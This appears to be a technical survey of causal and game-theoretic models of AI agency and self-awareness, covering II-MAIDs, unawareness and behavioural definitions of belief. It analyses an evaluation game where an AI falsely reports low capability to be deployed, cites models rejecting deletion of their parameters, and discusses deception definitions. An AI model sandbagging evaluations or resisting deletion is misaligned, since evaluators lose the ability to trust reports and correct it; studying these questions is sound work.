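The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Alice and Bob each get a year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets five years and the other goes free. Suppose the rules change so that both go free if they cooperate, but only Alice hears about it. Alice thinks that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, while Bob thinks that only mutual defection is. If Alice chooses at random and Bob defects, their expected total jail time rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the change only reduced a penalty.

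Suppose an experimenter wants to find out whether Bob is an agent. She makes Alice cooperate and offers a prize for mutual cooperation that is worth as much to each of them as avoiding two years in jail. If Bob knows about the prize, he compares a payoff of 1 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, and he cooperates. If he doesn't, he compares −1 with 0 and defects, as he always has. If the experimenter wrongly assumes that Bob knew, she will find no arrow from the payoffs to his policy. After enough experiments like this, she will classify his choice as a chance variable, because a capable agent that doesn't know about the changes behaves just like a fixed mechanism.

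A response to a change is therefore better evidence than no response. If a system doesn't respond, the experimenter can conclude little without good reason to think the system knew about the change. This is hard to establish for a language model, which may read that something has changed and not believe it.

### What counts as the agent in a language model

For humans, the living body is a reasonable answer to where the self is. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several possible answers for a language model. When a model writes "I", the word might refer to the underlying model, meaning its architecture and weights (the numbers it learned in training). It might also refer to the process running the model, which can serve many users at once, or only to the instance serving one user. Another possibility is the model together with the saved state of one conversation.

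There are at least two other candidates for the agent. *Agency from a causal perspective* lists "LLM simulacra", the characters that a language model plays, among agents ranging from bacteria to governments. The model together with its tools and stored memory might also count as a single agent.

The causal definition lets us compare these candidates by what each can adapt to. Suppose a language model advises customers on which of two couriers to use. North delivers 90% of its parcels on time and South 60%, and the model has learned in training to recommend North. Then the couriers swap staff, and their on-time rates swap too.

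The weights alone don't respond, because they stay the same after training. But if the developers retrain the model on the new delivery results, it will learn to recommend South, so the weights together with the training process do respond.

If the agent is a single instance, its decisions are only the messages in one conversation. If a customer mentions the swap, the instance will recommend South for the rest of that conversation. Instances that nobody tells about the swap will keep recommending North, and only 60% of the parcels they send that way will arrive on time.

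A character is harder to isolate. Suppose the same model also plays a villain in an interactive story who wants parcels to arrive late. The helpful assistant recommends North and the villain picks South. Both switch when they learn of the swap. If each character accounts for half of the conversations, North's share of all choices is 50% both before and after the swap. An experimenter who records only the choice of courier will see no change and find no agent. Recording the characters' choices separately reveals two agents with opposite goals.

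If delivery results come in only after a conversation ends, no single instance can learn of the swap from the results of its own advice. But a system that combines a model with tools can save the results and read them at the start of the next conversation, much as the slot-machine program learns from earlier rounds. It can then switch to South without any change to its weights. Its decisions include its searches and the notes it saves, as well as its messages.

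If a filter blocks one of the system's searches, the system's decision is still the search it tried to make. Kenton and colleagues treat human overrides similarly. They use a separate chance variable for the action that takes place, so that an agent's policy can respond to how the overrides work without the overrides counting as the agent's decisions.

| Candidate | Its decisions | How it could adapt to the swap |
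|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | None | It can't |
| Weights and the training process | The weights, or the model's outputs if the graph leaves the weights out | Retraining on new delivery results |
| One running instance | Messages in one conversation | Reading about the swap in that conversation |
| A trained character | Messages in that role, in any conversation | Reading about the swap, or retraining |
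| Model with tools and memory | Messages, searches and saved notes | Looking up results or reading earlier notes |

Under the procedure's grouping rule, whether many copies of a model are one agent or several depends on their goals. Copies that each try to satisfy their own customer would be separate agents, while copies working towards one shared result would count as a single agent, like the human and the robot in the assistance game. The procedure requires the experimenter to set the policy for each decision separately, but changing the shared weights changes the policies of all the copies at once. To test one copy separately, the experimenter would have to give it its own weights or instructions.

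A model's answer when asked what it is can depend on how its developers trained it, so the answer isn't enough to identify the agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights or a single instance. Models trained to identify with their weights together with their tools, access and memory rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19–70% of responses. For four of the five models tested, this rate was lower than when the model was trained to identify with its weights alone. Training can therefore change what a model treats as itself, whether or not it changes which of the model's outputs adapt to what.

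### Dependence on the chosen variables

The procedure finds agents among the variables that the modeller has listed, so a different list may give different agents. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a thermometer. If the variables are the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its reading is correct, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is a utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the correctness of the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility.

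They argue that these results don't contradict each other. A designer chose a blueprint, and thereby a thermometer, to get correct readings, and each graph shows part of this. On this view, whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on how one describes the system.

Some descriptions of a system may still be better than others. Some AI systems learn with two components, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that picks the action with the best estimate. When the graph separates these components, the procedure finds two agents, an actor whose goal is a high estimate and a critic whose goal is an accurate one. The procedure finds only one agent, whose goal is reward, in a simpler graph that doesn't separate them.

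Both graphs are accurate, but a third graph, with the critic as the only agent, is inaccurate. Someone who used it to analyse the system's incentives would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Once the variables are fixed, experiments can show that a graph is wrong.

The choice of variables still affects any claim about self-awareness. Suppose the courier system says that a note saved last week was its own decision. This is correct if the agent is the model with its tools and memory, but incorrect if the agent is the instance in today's conversation. A researcher who doesn't specify the agent can't tell whether the system has made a mistake.

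### Adaptation in training and in the running system

Another objection is that the adaptation may happen before the system is used. If someone modified a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat controlling it would carry on as before, so by the causal definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The training process is an agent, but the resulting policy usually isn't. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by contrast, lists such policies as agents.

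This may seem to attribute agency to the wrong thing, because someone who asks whether a language model knows its own decisions is asking about the model, not about the company's training run. By the same reasoning, a spinal reflex together with its evolutionary history would also be an agent, since humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world.

Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so people looking for goal-directed behaviour often need to include that process. For example, a content recommender might be rewarded during training for predicted clicks. If the predictions come from data on past users, a change in how content shifts people's opinions would change the predictions, and training would then produce a different policy. The system's effect on people's opinions therefore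 shapes what it recommends, even if it never learns anything after its release. This is a good reason to include training when assessing whether a system is safe, but it is less helpful for working out what the running system knows.

Language models complicate the distinction because they can adapt within a conversation while their weights stay the same. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how the modeller separates policy from observation. A model with fixed weights is a fixed rule that maps the text so far to the next output, or to probabilities for it. If the whole conversation counts as an observation, the customer's message about the couriers is another input, the policy never changes, and the model isn't an agent. If the earlier messages help to set the policy for the later ones, the policy changes from recommending North to recommending South.

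The same choice arises for the mouse. If it always learns in the same way, one could treat its entire history as an observation and say that its policy never changes. Kenton and colleagues instead treat earlier trials as shaping the policy. Fixed weights are therefore not enough to show that a running instance of a model isn't an agent.

Drawing the line within the conversation could also include systems that are too simple to be agents. A program that recommends South whenever it reads the word "swapped" would appear to adapt. To rule it out, an experimenter could make other changes, such as saying that the couriers have swapped twice, or that South is slower but the customer now wants the parcel to arrive late. A running instance that responds correctly to many such changes can reasonably be called an agent, provided the modeller specifies which messages set its policy and which it only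 observes.

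## Writing down what an agent believes about the game and its own part in it

An agent can play a game without knowing which game it is. For example, a running instance of a language model may not know whether its user is testing it, what the tester can see, or whether anyone will act on its reply. An ordinary MAID cannot represent this uncertainty, because every agent in it knows the whole game. Foxabbott and colleagues represent it by giving each agent its own beliefs about the game and about the other agents' beliefs.

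### Games that contain beliefs about games

The resulting model is an incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID. It is a triple (N, S*, W), where N is the set of agents, W is a set of subjective games (the paper uses a different symbol), and S* is the member of W that describes the real situation. Each subjective game S consists of a MAID and, for every agent i, a probability distribution over W. Pⁱ(S′ | S) is the probability that agent i gives to S′ when the real situation is S.

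Since every member of W includes beliefs about members of W, a short list of games can represent beliefs about beliefs to any depth. The probability that agent i expects agent j to give to S″ is

Σ Pⁱ(S′ | S*) × Pʲ(S″ | S′)

where the sum runs over every S′ in W. Each further level of belief adds another factor. An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every agent gives probability 1 to S*.

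In the evaluation game, the AI reports its capability, and the human sees both the capability and the report and wants to deploy only an honest system. Suppose that the AI mistakes this for a test of how capable it is. It believes that the human sees only the report, gains 1 by deploying a weak system and loses 5 by deploying a strong one. It also believes that the human agrees with all this. Two subjective games are enough to describe the case:

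| Subjective game | Type of test | What the AI is certain of | What the human is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sᴴ (the real situation) | Honesty | Sᴬ | Sᴴ |
| Sᴬ | Capability | Sᴬ | Sᴬ |

In the top row, the AI is certain of Sᴬ, so the bottom row shows what it thinks the human believes, which is also Sᴬ with certainty. But the human in the top row knows exactly what the AI has got wrong.

### What the mistake costs

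The capability test has an equilibrium in which the AI always reports low capability and the human deploys it only after a report of "low". The human learns nothing from the report, but deploying is still worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, while refusing is worth 0. The AI therefore expects to be deployed every time and to get a utility of 1. It thinks honest reports would give it only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the human would refuse to deploy it whenever its capability was high.

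In reality, the human can see when the report is dishonest, which happens one time in ten, and refuses to deploy the AI in those cases. Lying therefore lowers the AI's utility from 1 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although the AI believes that lying raises it from 0.8 to 1. The human also does slightly worse, getting 0.9 instead of 1.

This pair of policies isn't an equilibrium of either game. In the honesty test, the AI would gain by switching to honest reports. In the capability test, the human couldn't follow the policy, since it depends on seeing the AI's capability. Someone who analysed either game on its own would not predict what happens. The mistake would also be hard to spot from outside, because the mistaken AI and an honest one give the same report nine times out of ten.

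### The assumption that agents know their own beliefs

An II-MAID must satisfy what Foxabbott and colleagues, following John Harsanyi, call the coherence condition. For every agent i and every subjective game S,

Pⁱ({S′ in W : Pⁱ(· | S′) = Pⁱ(· | S)} | S) = 1

Coherence means that each agent is certain that it has exactly the beliefs it has. The mistaken AI meets this condition because it is certain of Sᴬ in both rows of the table. Coherence would fail if the AI were certain of Sᴴ in the bottom row, because it would then be sure that it was taking a capability test and also sure that it believed it was taking an honesty test.

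The justification for this condition is that each agent "observes" its own beliefs at the start of the game, so the model assumes self-knowledge. It doesn't explain how an AI gains access to its beliefs, and no choice of probabilities could represent a system that is 90% sure someone is testing it but believes it is only 50% sure. An agent in an II-MAID can be wrong about the rules, the other agents and what they think of it, but never about what it believes. The condition is therefore not evidence about whether a language model can report its own beliefs accurately, because it assumes that agents know what they believe.

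Foxabbott and colleagues do drop another traditional assumption. Most work on incomplete information requires a common prior, which is a probability distribution p over W that all the agents start from. They may disagree later, but only because they have observed different things. Formally, for every agent i and every S′,

p(S′) = Σ Pⁱ(S′ | S) × p(S)

where the sum runs over every S in W. The mistaken AI gives Sᴴ probability 0 in both rows of the table, so putting Sᴴ in place of S′ gives p(Sᴴ) = 0. An agent that starts by giving the real situation no chance can't become certain of it by updating on evidence, yet the human is certain of it. (Strictly, the equation itself has a solution, with all the probability on Sᴬ. The problem is that this solution excludes the situation that the two are actually in.)

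A modeller could keep the common prior by making the AI slightly less sure. Both sides might start with a 1% chance of an honesty test, after which the human learns which test it is and the AI doesn't. But then the human, too, would have to treat the real situation as the outcome of a lottery that had only a 1% chance of producing it, which is odd if the human designed the test. Foxabbott and colleagues also quote a textbook by Michael Maschler and colleagues, according to which the situations that fit a common prior have measure zero among all possible situations.

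### Why Nash equilibrium predicts too little

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that every finite II-MAID whose agents have perfect recall has at least one Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to that agent's own beliefs. But this requirement doesn't limit what an agent would do in a game to which it assigns zero probability.

The human's policy has to cover six cases. Four belong to the honesty test, one for each combination of capability and report, and two belong to the capability test, where the human sees only the report. The human is certain that the last two will never arise, so tossing a coin in them doesn't reduce its expected utility, and an equilibrium can include the coin toss. But the AI believes that only those two cases can arise, so it has to choose its report assuming the human will toss a coin.

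The AI has no reason to expect a coin toss from a human it considers rational. It believes that the human also takes this for a capability test, and a human with that belief would gain 0.4 by deploying if the AI always reports low capability. The prediction also rules out almost nothing, because both reports are worth 0 to the AI against a coin toss, so every policy from complete honesty to constant lying is a best response.

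Their alternative works upwards from a finite stack of beliefs. At the bottom, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary decision problem for one agent. The modeller solves that problem, puts the solution into the level above as a fixed policy, and repeats this until every agent in the real game has a policy. They call the result a recursive best response. For the evaluation game it takes three steps:

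1. The AI believes that the human expects honest reports. Such a human would gain 1 by deploying after "low" and lose 5 by deploying after "high", and so would deploy only after "low".
2. The AI expects this, so "low" is worth 1 to it and "high" is worth −1. It always reports "low".
3. The real human foresees step 2 and can see the AI's capability, and so deploys the AI when its capability is low and refuses when it is high.

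This gives 0.8 for the AI and 0.9 for the human, as we expected from the story. But the answer depends on the assumption at the bottom. Suppose the AI believed that the human expected it to lie every time. Such a human would take "high" to mean low capability and deploy only after "high". The AI would then always report "high", expecting 1 and receiving 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. In the capability test, the AI's utility doesn't depend on whether its report is true, so the meanings of "high" and "low" have to come from outside the game. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that honesty may be the default expectation, which is plausible but is an extra premise about this particular AI.

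Finite stacks have had some success in practice. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, built a rock-paper-scissors player that considers whether its opponent follows a predictable pattern, tries to beat someone who exploits that pattern, or reasons two steps further. If the predicted move is rock, the successive replies are paper, scissors, rock and paper, so further reasoning soon repeats earlier moves. The program beat all ten leading entries from an earlier computer tournament, playing each in ten matches of 3,000 rounds. One of the ten was a version of the tournament's winner that did not switch to random play when losing. This is good evidence that a few levels are enough to model opponents in a simple game, but the matches did not test whether the program represented itself correctly.

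The finite version of an II-MAID also treats self-knowledge differently. The AI's subjective game specifies beliefs for every agent except the AI. It includes a model of the human, and perhaps of the human's model of the AI, but no entry for the AI's own beliefs. The AI therefore has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and so can't be wrong about them.

### Awareness as the chance of facing one's own decision

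Foxabbott and colleagues don't define awareness of one's own decisions, but one of their technical terms suggests a definition. In an II-MAID, an information set I is a pair that consists of what an agent observes and which actions are open to it. An agent could encounter I in a subjective game if that game contains a decision of the agent's with the same possible observation and the same actions. They use this to pick out the games that an agent should consider when it chooses. The following reading goes beyond their paper. If agent i in fact faces I, its awareness of that decision is

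aⁱ(I) = Σ Pⁱ(S′ | S*)

where the sum runs over the subjective games S′ in which i could encounter I. This is the probability that the agent gives to games in which it could face the decision it really does face.

Suppose that an AI knows its capability is high and will soon have to report "high" or "low". Beforehand, it considers three possibilities:

| What the AI thinks may be going on | Probability | Who or what produces the report | Could the AI encounter I? |
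|---|---|---|---|
| An honesty test | 0.5 | The AI | Yes |
| A capability test | 0.2 | The AI | Yes |
| An automatic readout | 0.3 | A monitoring program | No |

Its awareness of the decision is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The mistaken AI from the evaluation game has an awareness of 1 because it knows that it will observe its capability and choose between the two reports, even though it is wrong about what the human sees and wants. The definition rightly separates awareness of a decision from understanding what the decision is for, since someone can know they are signing a contract without understanding its terms.

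We can learn little about an AI's awareness from the report itself. The AI in the table expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from "high" and −0.3 from "low", so it reports "high". The readout doesn't affect the comparison, because the AI's choice would make no difference there. An AI with probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93 has an awareness of only 0.07, but it would also choose "high", because it expects 0.03 from "high" and −0.03 from "low".

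How the AI prepares is more revealing. Suppose it can give up 0.1 in advance to learn which type of test it faces. With that knowledge, it would get 1 in either test, so the AI in the table would expect 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.4. The other AI would gain just 0.04, so only the first AI should give up the 0.1. This comparison works only because the AIs agree about the relative odds of the two tests. An AI that was sure it would face an honesty test wouldn't give up the 0.1 either, despite having an awareness of 1.

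Awareness also depends on when it is measured. When the request for a report arrives, the AI can rule out the automatic readout, and its awareness rises to 1, as it would for any agent that gave the decision some chance beforehand. The definition therefore measures whether an agent expects a decision before it arrives. An agent with an awareness of 0 cannot update in this way, because it gave the decision no chance. The recursive method excludes such agents by assuming open-mindedness, which here means that awareness is above 0 for every decision an agent could encounter.

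This way of matching decisions is crude because it compares only their observations and actions. If the AI expects a quiz in which it sees a puzzle's difficulty, "high" or "low", and repeats it, the observation and actions match those of the real decision, so the AI would count as aware of a decision it has never thought about. But if it expects the evaluation with a third option, such as "no comment", the sets of actions differ and its awareness is 0. A modeller can fix the first problem by giving each decision variable the same identity in every subjective game, and the second by letting an agent be aware of some of its actions but not others.

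The treatment of "I" is harder to repair. Every subjective game has the same agents, and the definition assumes that agent i looks for decisions that belong to i. If an AI knows everything about systems A and B except which of them it is, the definition can't represent that doubt, because the AI's beliefs are already labelled A. Awareness of 1 means that A is certain that A may face the decision. Like Castañeda's soldier, A could believe this without believing "I may face it".

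### Zero probability and missing concepts

An awareness of 0 could mean that the AI considered whether the report was its own decision and concluded that it wasn't, or that it has no concept of a report and so has never considered the question. Logicians and economists have studied this difference for decades under the name "unawareness".

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) introduces a logic in which an agent may implicitly believe whatever follows from its information, but can explicitly believe something only if it is also aware of the concepts involved. An AI might therefore not explicitly believe that it controls the report, even if its information implies that the report depends on its own output. In this logic, the modeller has to specify what each agent is aware of, whereas Lorini and Song (2022) compute it from the agent's belief base, its stock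 of explicit beliefs.

An ordinary probability distribution can't represent an agent that has never thought of a claim. If E is the claim that the report is the AI's own decision, the distribution gives E and not-E probabilities that add up to 1, but an agent that has never thought of E should have no probability for either. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) therefore replaces the usual single set of states with several, which differ in how much they can describe. For the AI, a rich set might contain four states, one for each combination of high or low capability and whether the report is its own decision. A poorer set would contain only "high capability" and "low capability". An AI that reasons with the poorer set assigns 0.1 to high capability and 0.9 to low capability, and its probability for E is undefined.

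Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* shows how choices can reveal whether someone is certain an event won't happen or has never thought of it. For example, a person buying a firm that may face a lawsuit could be offered two contracts, one in which the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit and one in which the seller does. A buyer who is indifferent between them may be certain there will be no lawsuit, or may never have thought of one. Under a third contract, the seller bears the cost but receives extra money if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit will object to paying the extra money. Only a buyer who has never thought of the lawsuit will be indifferent between all three contracts.

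The same method works for the AI. Under one contract it loses 0.1 if the report is its own decision (E), and under a second it loses 0.1 if the report isn't. An AI that gives E probability 0.7 expects to lose 0.07 under the first contract and 0.03 under the second. One that gives E probability 0 expects to lose nothing under the first and 0.1 under the second. The two expected losses add up to 0.1 for any AI that assigns E a probability, but an AI that is unaware of E expects no loss from either contract.

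Offering the contracts requires mentioning the report, so an AI that reads them carefully may acquire the concept and then answer like one that already had it. Schipper considers decision-makers who always read the fine print and concludes that their choices reveal very little about what they were unaware of. A tester might instead look for unprompted behaviour, such as whether the AI ever prepares for the decision, but an AI that has dismissed the possibility would look the same as one that has never thought of it.

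An II-MAID seems able to distinguish disbelief from unawareness, since different subjective games can contain different variables. One could say that the AI disbelieves that the report is its decision if it gives positive probability only to games in which the report is a chance variable or someone else's decision. It would be unaware of the decision if none of those games contained the report. Awareness as defined above is 0 in both cases, even though the games differ.

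The rest of the framework doesn't fit this well. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to a type of game tree in which all agents know what everyone would believe in every possible situation, so an AI with no concept of a report would have to know what the human believes in situations that involve one. Schipper makes a similar objection to representing unawareness as zero probability in one large set of states. A modeller can always use such probabilities to predict the agent's choices correctly, but they aren't the agent's own opinions, because an agent can't coherently give something zero probability on the grounds that it has never thought of it.

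### Players who don't know their own moves

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* includes players' missing concepts in the definition of the game. Its model consists of a collection of games, the one game in that collection that describes reality, and a function F. For any point in any of these games, F gives the game that the player about to move believes is being played and the points in that game where the player might be. A player's awareness can grow during play but never shrinks.

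In the paper's main example, the first player can go down, which ends the game with 1 for each player, or across, which gives the second player a turn. If the second player goes across, the first player gets 0 and the second gets 2. If the second player goes down, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 3. A second player who knows both of their moves will go down, but one who doesn't know they can go down will go across and get 2 instead of 3.

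Suppose the first player thinks the second is unaware of the move with probability p. If an aware second player would go down, going across is worth 2(1 − p) to the first player and going down is worth 1, so the first player should go across only if p is less than one half. When p is 0.6, the first player expects 0.8 from going across, so they go down and both players get 1. This happens even if the second player was aware of the move, in which case going across would have given the first player 2 and the second 3.

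Such players can't plan for everything in advance, because they can't decide what to do with a move they have never thought of. The paper therefore gives a player a separate strategy for each game they might come to believe in, almost as if each strategy belonged to a different player. An II-MAID instead requires a policy even for situations the agent considers impossible.

This model describes awareness in more detail than the encounterability measure does, because it records which moves a player knows. An unaware second player knows that it is their turn but knows only one of their two moves. The encounterability measure would put their awareness at 0, the same as for someone who didn't know they were playing, because the sets of actions don't match.

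The model also lets players suspect that they are missing something, by adding a "virtual" move to a player's picture of the game. The player can't say what the move is, but can estimate what would follow from it, much as a chess program stops searching at some depth and scores the position. An agent might delay a decision because it suspects that it has an option it hasn't thought of. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) expresses such a suspicion in logic, using a formula meaning that there is some fact the agent is unaware of, without naming the fact. This first version couldn't describe an agent that was unsure whether it was aware of everything. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) removes this limit by letting the available language differ between possible worlds.

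In the games with unaware players, a player may not know what they can do but is still assumed to know what they believe. One condition on F requires that at every point a player considers possible, they believe the same game is being played, and consider the same points possible, as they do at the actual point. This is close to the coherence condition, with games and positions in place of probabilities.

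### Being wrong about one's own decision procedure

Agents can also misjudge how they will decide. The networks that Gal and Pfeffer used for rock-paper-scissors can describe an agent that doubts its own future rationality. Each network is made up of blocks, and each block is a MAID that represents one view of the situation. Inside a block, the variable Mod[β, D] gives agent β's beliefs about which block the owner of decision D uses to make that decision. If β is the owner, these are beliefs about how β itself will decide. Foxabbott and colleagues describe these networks as assuming a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer also give an example without one, in which the managers of two baseball teams disagree about how fast a runner is.

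One of their examples is about a toothpaste company that must decide whether to advertise and then whether to raise production. Advertising increases the chance of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7. The executives know, however, that if they advertise they will become overconfident and put the chance at 0.9. These are the expected profits at the true probabilities:

| Advertise? | Raise production? | Profit if sales are high | Profit if sales are low | Expected profit |
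|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70 | −140 | 7 |
| Yes | No | 50 | −40 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| No | No | 60 | −30 | 15 |

The loss of 140 replaces the 70 that Gal and Pfeffer print. With a loss of 70, the plan in the first row would earn 28, more than any other, and overconfidence would do no harm. The larger loss produces the result they describe. Overconfident executives would expect 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 140 = 49 from raising production and 41 from leaving it alone, so they would raise it. If they advertise, then, the company will really earn 7 on average. They foresee this, so they don't advertise and settle for 15.

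The network has two strategies for each decision. The best-response strategy is what the agent should do given its beliefs in that block, and the actually played strategy is what it will do. After advertising, the executives' best response is to leave production alone, but the strategy they actually play is to raise it. In an ordinary game the two strategies are the same, because agents by assumption do what is best for them.

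Within a block, though, the executives' belief about which procedure they will use is correct by construction, because the same variable, Mod[company, raise production], represents that belief and determines how they make the decision. If it gives the overconfident block a probability of 0.3, the executives correctly believe that there is a 30% chance they will be overconfident. Other agents have their own Mod variables for the same decision, so a competitor can misjudge the company.

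A modeller can get around this by adding a naive block, although Gal and Pfeffer don't do so. The naive block is a copy of reality except that the executives expect to stay rational after advertising. In the real block, the executives use the naive block to decide whether to advertise and the overconfident block to decide on production. They advertise because they expect to earn 23, then raise production and earn 7 on average. Because of their mistake about their own decision procedure, they earn 8 less than if they had not advertised.

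The mistake now appears as a difference between the block the executives reason with and the block that describes what they do. The modeller has to supply both. Gal and Pfeffer also forbid any chain of self-models that leads back to its starting point, because the corresponding MAID would contain a loop. The executives may use a simpler model of themselves, but that model can't depend on the reasoning that uses it.

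## Defining self-awareness by how decisions change with information

In an II-MAID, the modeller writes down each agent's beliefs as probabilities. Nobody can do this reliably for a real AI system, so some researchers define belief by what the agent does. Under this definition, an agent believes it is raining if it acts the way it would after seeing the rain. Comparing what an agent does with what it would do if it had more information can also define several kinds of self-awareness.

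### Belief as a difference in behaviour

Ward and three colleagues proposed the definition in 2023 in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper on deception. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, restate it and build on it. They use structural causal games, in which the policies and the noise together determine everything that happens. Let e be one setting of all the noise variables and S a statement about variables in the game. D(e) is the decision the agent makes, and D[S true](e) and D[S false](e) are the decisions it would make if it observed S to be true or false. In this slightly simplified notation:

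- The agent responds to S if D[S true](e) ≠ D[S false](e).
- The agent believes S if it responds to S and D(e) = D[S true](e).

The belief may be false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives the example of a player who is either strong or weak and either defends or retreats. The opponent does best to attack only if the player retreats. If a weak player defends, the opponent does not attack. It would act the same way if it had observed that the player was strong, so it falsely believes that the player is strong.

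In the evaluation game, the mistaken AI thinks it is taking a capability test, but it is actually taking an honesty test. Let S be the statement "this is an honesty test". When the AI's capability is high, it would report "high" if it observed S to be true and "low" if it observed S to be false. In fact it reports "low", so it believes that S is false. When its capability is low, as it is in nine cases out of ten, it would report "low" either way. Its report then doesn't depend on S, so by this definition it has no belief about the type of test, although its view of the test hasn't changed.

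The definition also leaves out degrees of confidence. Suppose an AI with high capability assigns probability p to the honesty test and 1 − p to the capability test. Its expected payoff is 2p − 1 for reporting "high" and 1 − 2p for reporting "low", so it will report "high" whenever p is above one half. Under the definition, an AI that is 51% sure it is taking an honesty test therefore believes this just as much as one that is certain.

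Under this definition, an agent can even believe something it considers unlikely. Suppose someone leaving the house thinks that rain has a probability of 0.3, snow 0.3 and dry weather 0.4, and that it can't rain and snow at once. Taking a coat is worth 1 in rain or snow and −1 in dry weather, and leaving it is worth 0. Taking the coat has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so they take it. They would also take it if they saw rain. If they learned only that it wasn't raining, the probability of snow would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and they would leave the coat. They therefore respond to "it is raining" and act as though it were true. The same reasoning applies to snow, so they believe both that it is raining and that it is snowing.

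In the published version of *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that holding a belief stops a model from endorsing contradictory beliefs. Their definition rules out believing both S and not-S, because one decision can't match two different ones. But it allows an agent to believe two other statements that can't both be true, as in the coat example. A tester could reduce the problem by offering more options, such as an umbrella that is useful only in rain, so that different possibilities call for different choices.

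### Ten concepts from two functions

Chen and colleagues use this approach in a definition of self-consciousness for language models. They take its outline from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two co-authors, who distinguish two functions of conscious processing and say a system can have either without the other. The first is global availability, which is why a driver who sees a red light can brake, remember the light and tell someone about it. The second is self-monitoring, in which a system tracks its own computations and has some sense of whether they are right.

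Chen and colleagues divide these functions into ten concepts. Global availability covers situational awareness, sequential planning, belief and intention. Self-monitoring covers self-reflection, self-improvement, harm, deception, "known knowns" and "known unknowns". They define all ten with structural causal games and match each to a set of test questions for language models.

The definition of known knowns concerns two wordings, Sα and Sβ, of one statement. It has two conditions:

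D[Sα](e) = D[Sβ](e)

EU(π[true]) = EU(π[Sα]) = EU(π[Sβ]) > EU(π[false])

EU is the agent's expected utility. π[Sα] and π[Sβ] are its policies when it receives each wording, and π[true] and π[false] are the policies that give the right and the wrong answer. In words, the agent must decide the same way whichever wording it gets, and it must be right.

Chen and colleagues' example of two wordings doesn't work. If a is true and b is false, then "a and b" and "neither a nor b" are both false, and they treat the two as forms of the same statement. But suppose a means that North is a reliable courier and b means that South is. An agent that hears "both couriers are reliable" might pick the cheaper one, while an agent that hears "neither courier is reliable" might deliver the parcel itself. Two sentences are equivalent only if they have the same truth value in every case, and the definition needs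 equivalent wordings.

Even with proper paraphrases, the conditions require an agent to have knowledge but not to know what it knows. A lookup table that stored the right answer under every wording would pass without monitoring anything. Ward cites a more demanding ability, predicting which questions one will be able to answer correctly, as evidence of introspection.

For known unknowns, the condition is

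EU(π[true]) > EU(π[con]) > EU(π[false])

where π[con] is a conservative policy, such as answering "I do not know". Suppose a right answer is worth 1, "I do not know" is worth 0.2 and a wrong answer is worth −1. The inequality then holds whatever the agent does, because the agent's own policy doesn't appear in it. The accompanying text adds that the agent's decision must bring a utility between the best and the worst. That isn't enough either, since an agent that tosses a coin to answer a yes-or-no question expects 0, which is also between 1 and −1.

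One possible repair to the definition uses the idea of a response. Let K be the statement that the agent would get a given question right if it tried. An agent knows the limits of its knowledge if it answers when K is true and says "I do not know" when K is false, without being told whether K is true. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and "I do not know" scores 0.2. On ten yes-or-no questions of which it knows six, such an agent averages (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.2)/10 = 0.68. An agent that guesses the other four averages 0.6, and one that never answers averages 0.2. Only the first agent satisfies the repaired definition, though all three satisfy the original wording on the four questions they can't answer.

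Chen and colleagues' definition of intention leaves out a step. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* explains that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is a sufficient reason for choosing its policy over an alternative. The test is whether the agent would accept the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed. If the mouse on the ice were sure to end up on the right whichever way it chose, both choices would be worth 0.9, and it would no longer have a reason to choose right. It therefore intends to end up on the right. Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't guarantee the outcome. It requires only that the alternative be at least as good as the agent's policy, which fails for the mouse because going left is worth 0.3 and going right is worth 0.7. Under this formula, an agent with the best policy intends nothing unless another policy ties with it. Their definition of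 deception has the same fault because it requires one agent to cause another's decision intentionally.

Sequential planning doesn't fit the framework either, for a different reason. The paper defines an agent as planning if each of its decisions takes it from one subgoal to the next until it reaches its goal. But the paper also assumes that every agent in the game has just one decision.

### Situational awareness in two situations

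An agent's situation, s, covers its identity, its stage (such as testing) and its impact on the world. Chen and colleagues divide the parents of the agent's decision into s and everything else. The agent is then situationally aware of s if

D(e) = D[told s](e)

In words, it already decides as it would if someone explicitly told it its situation.

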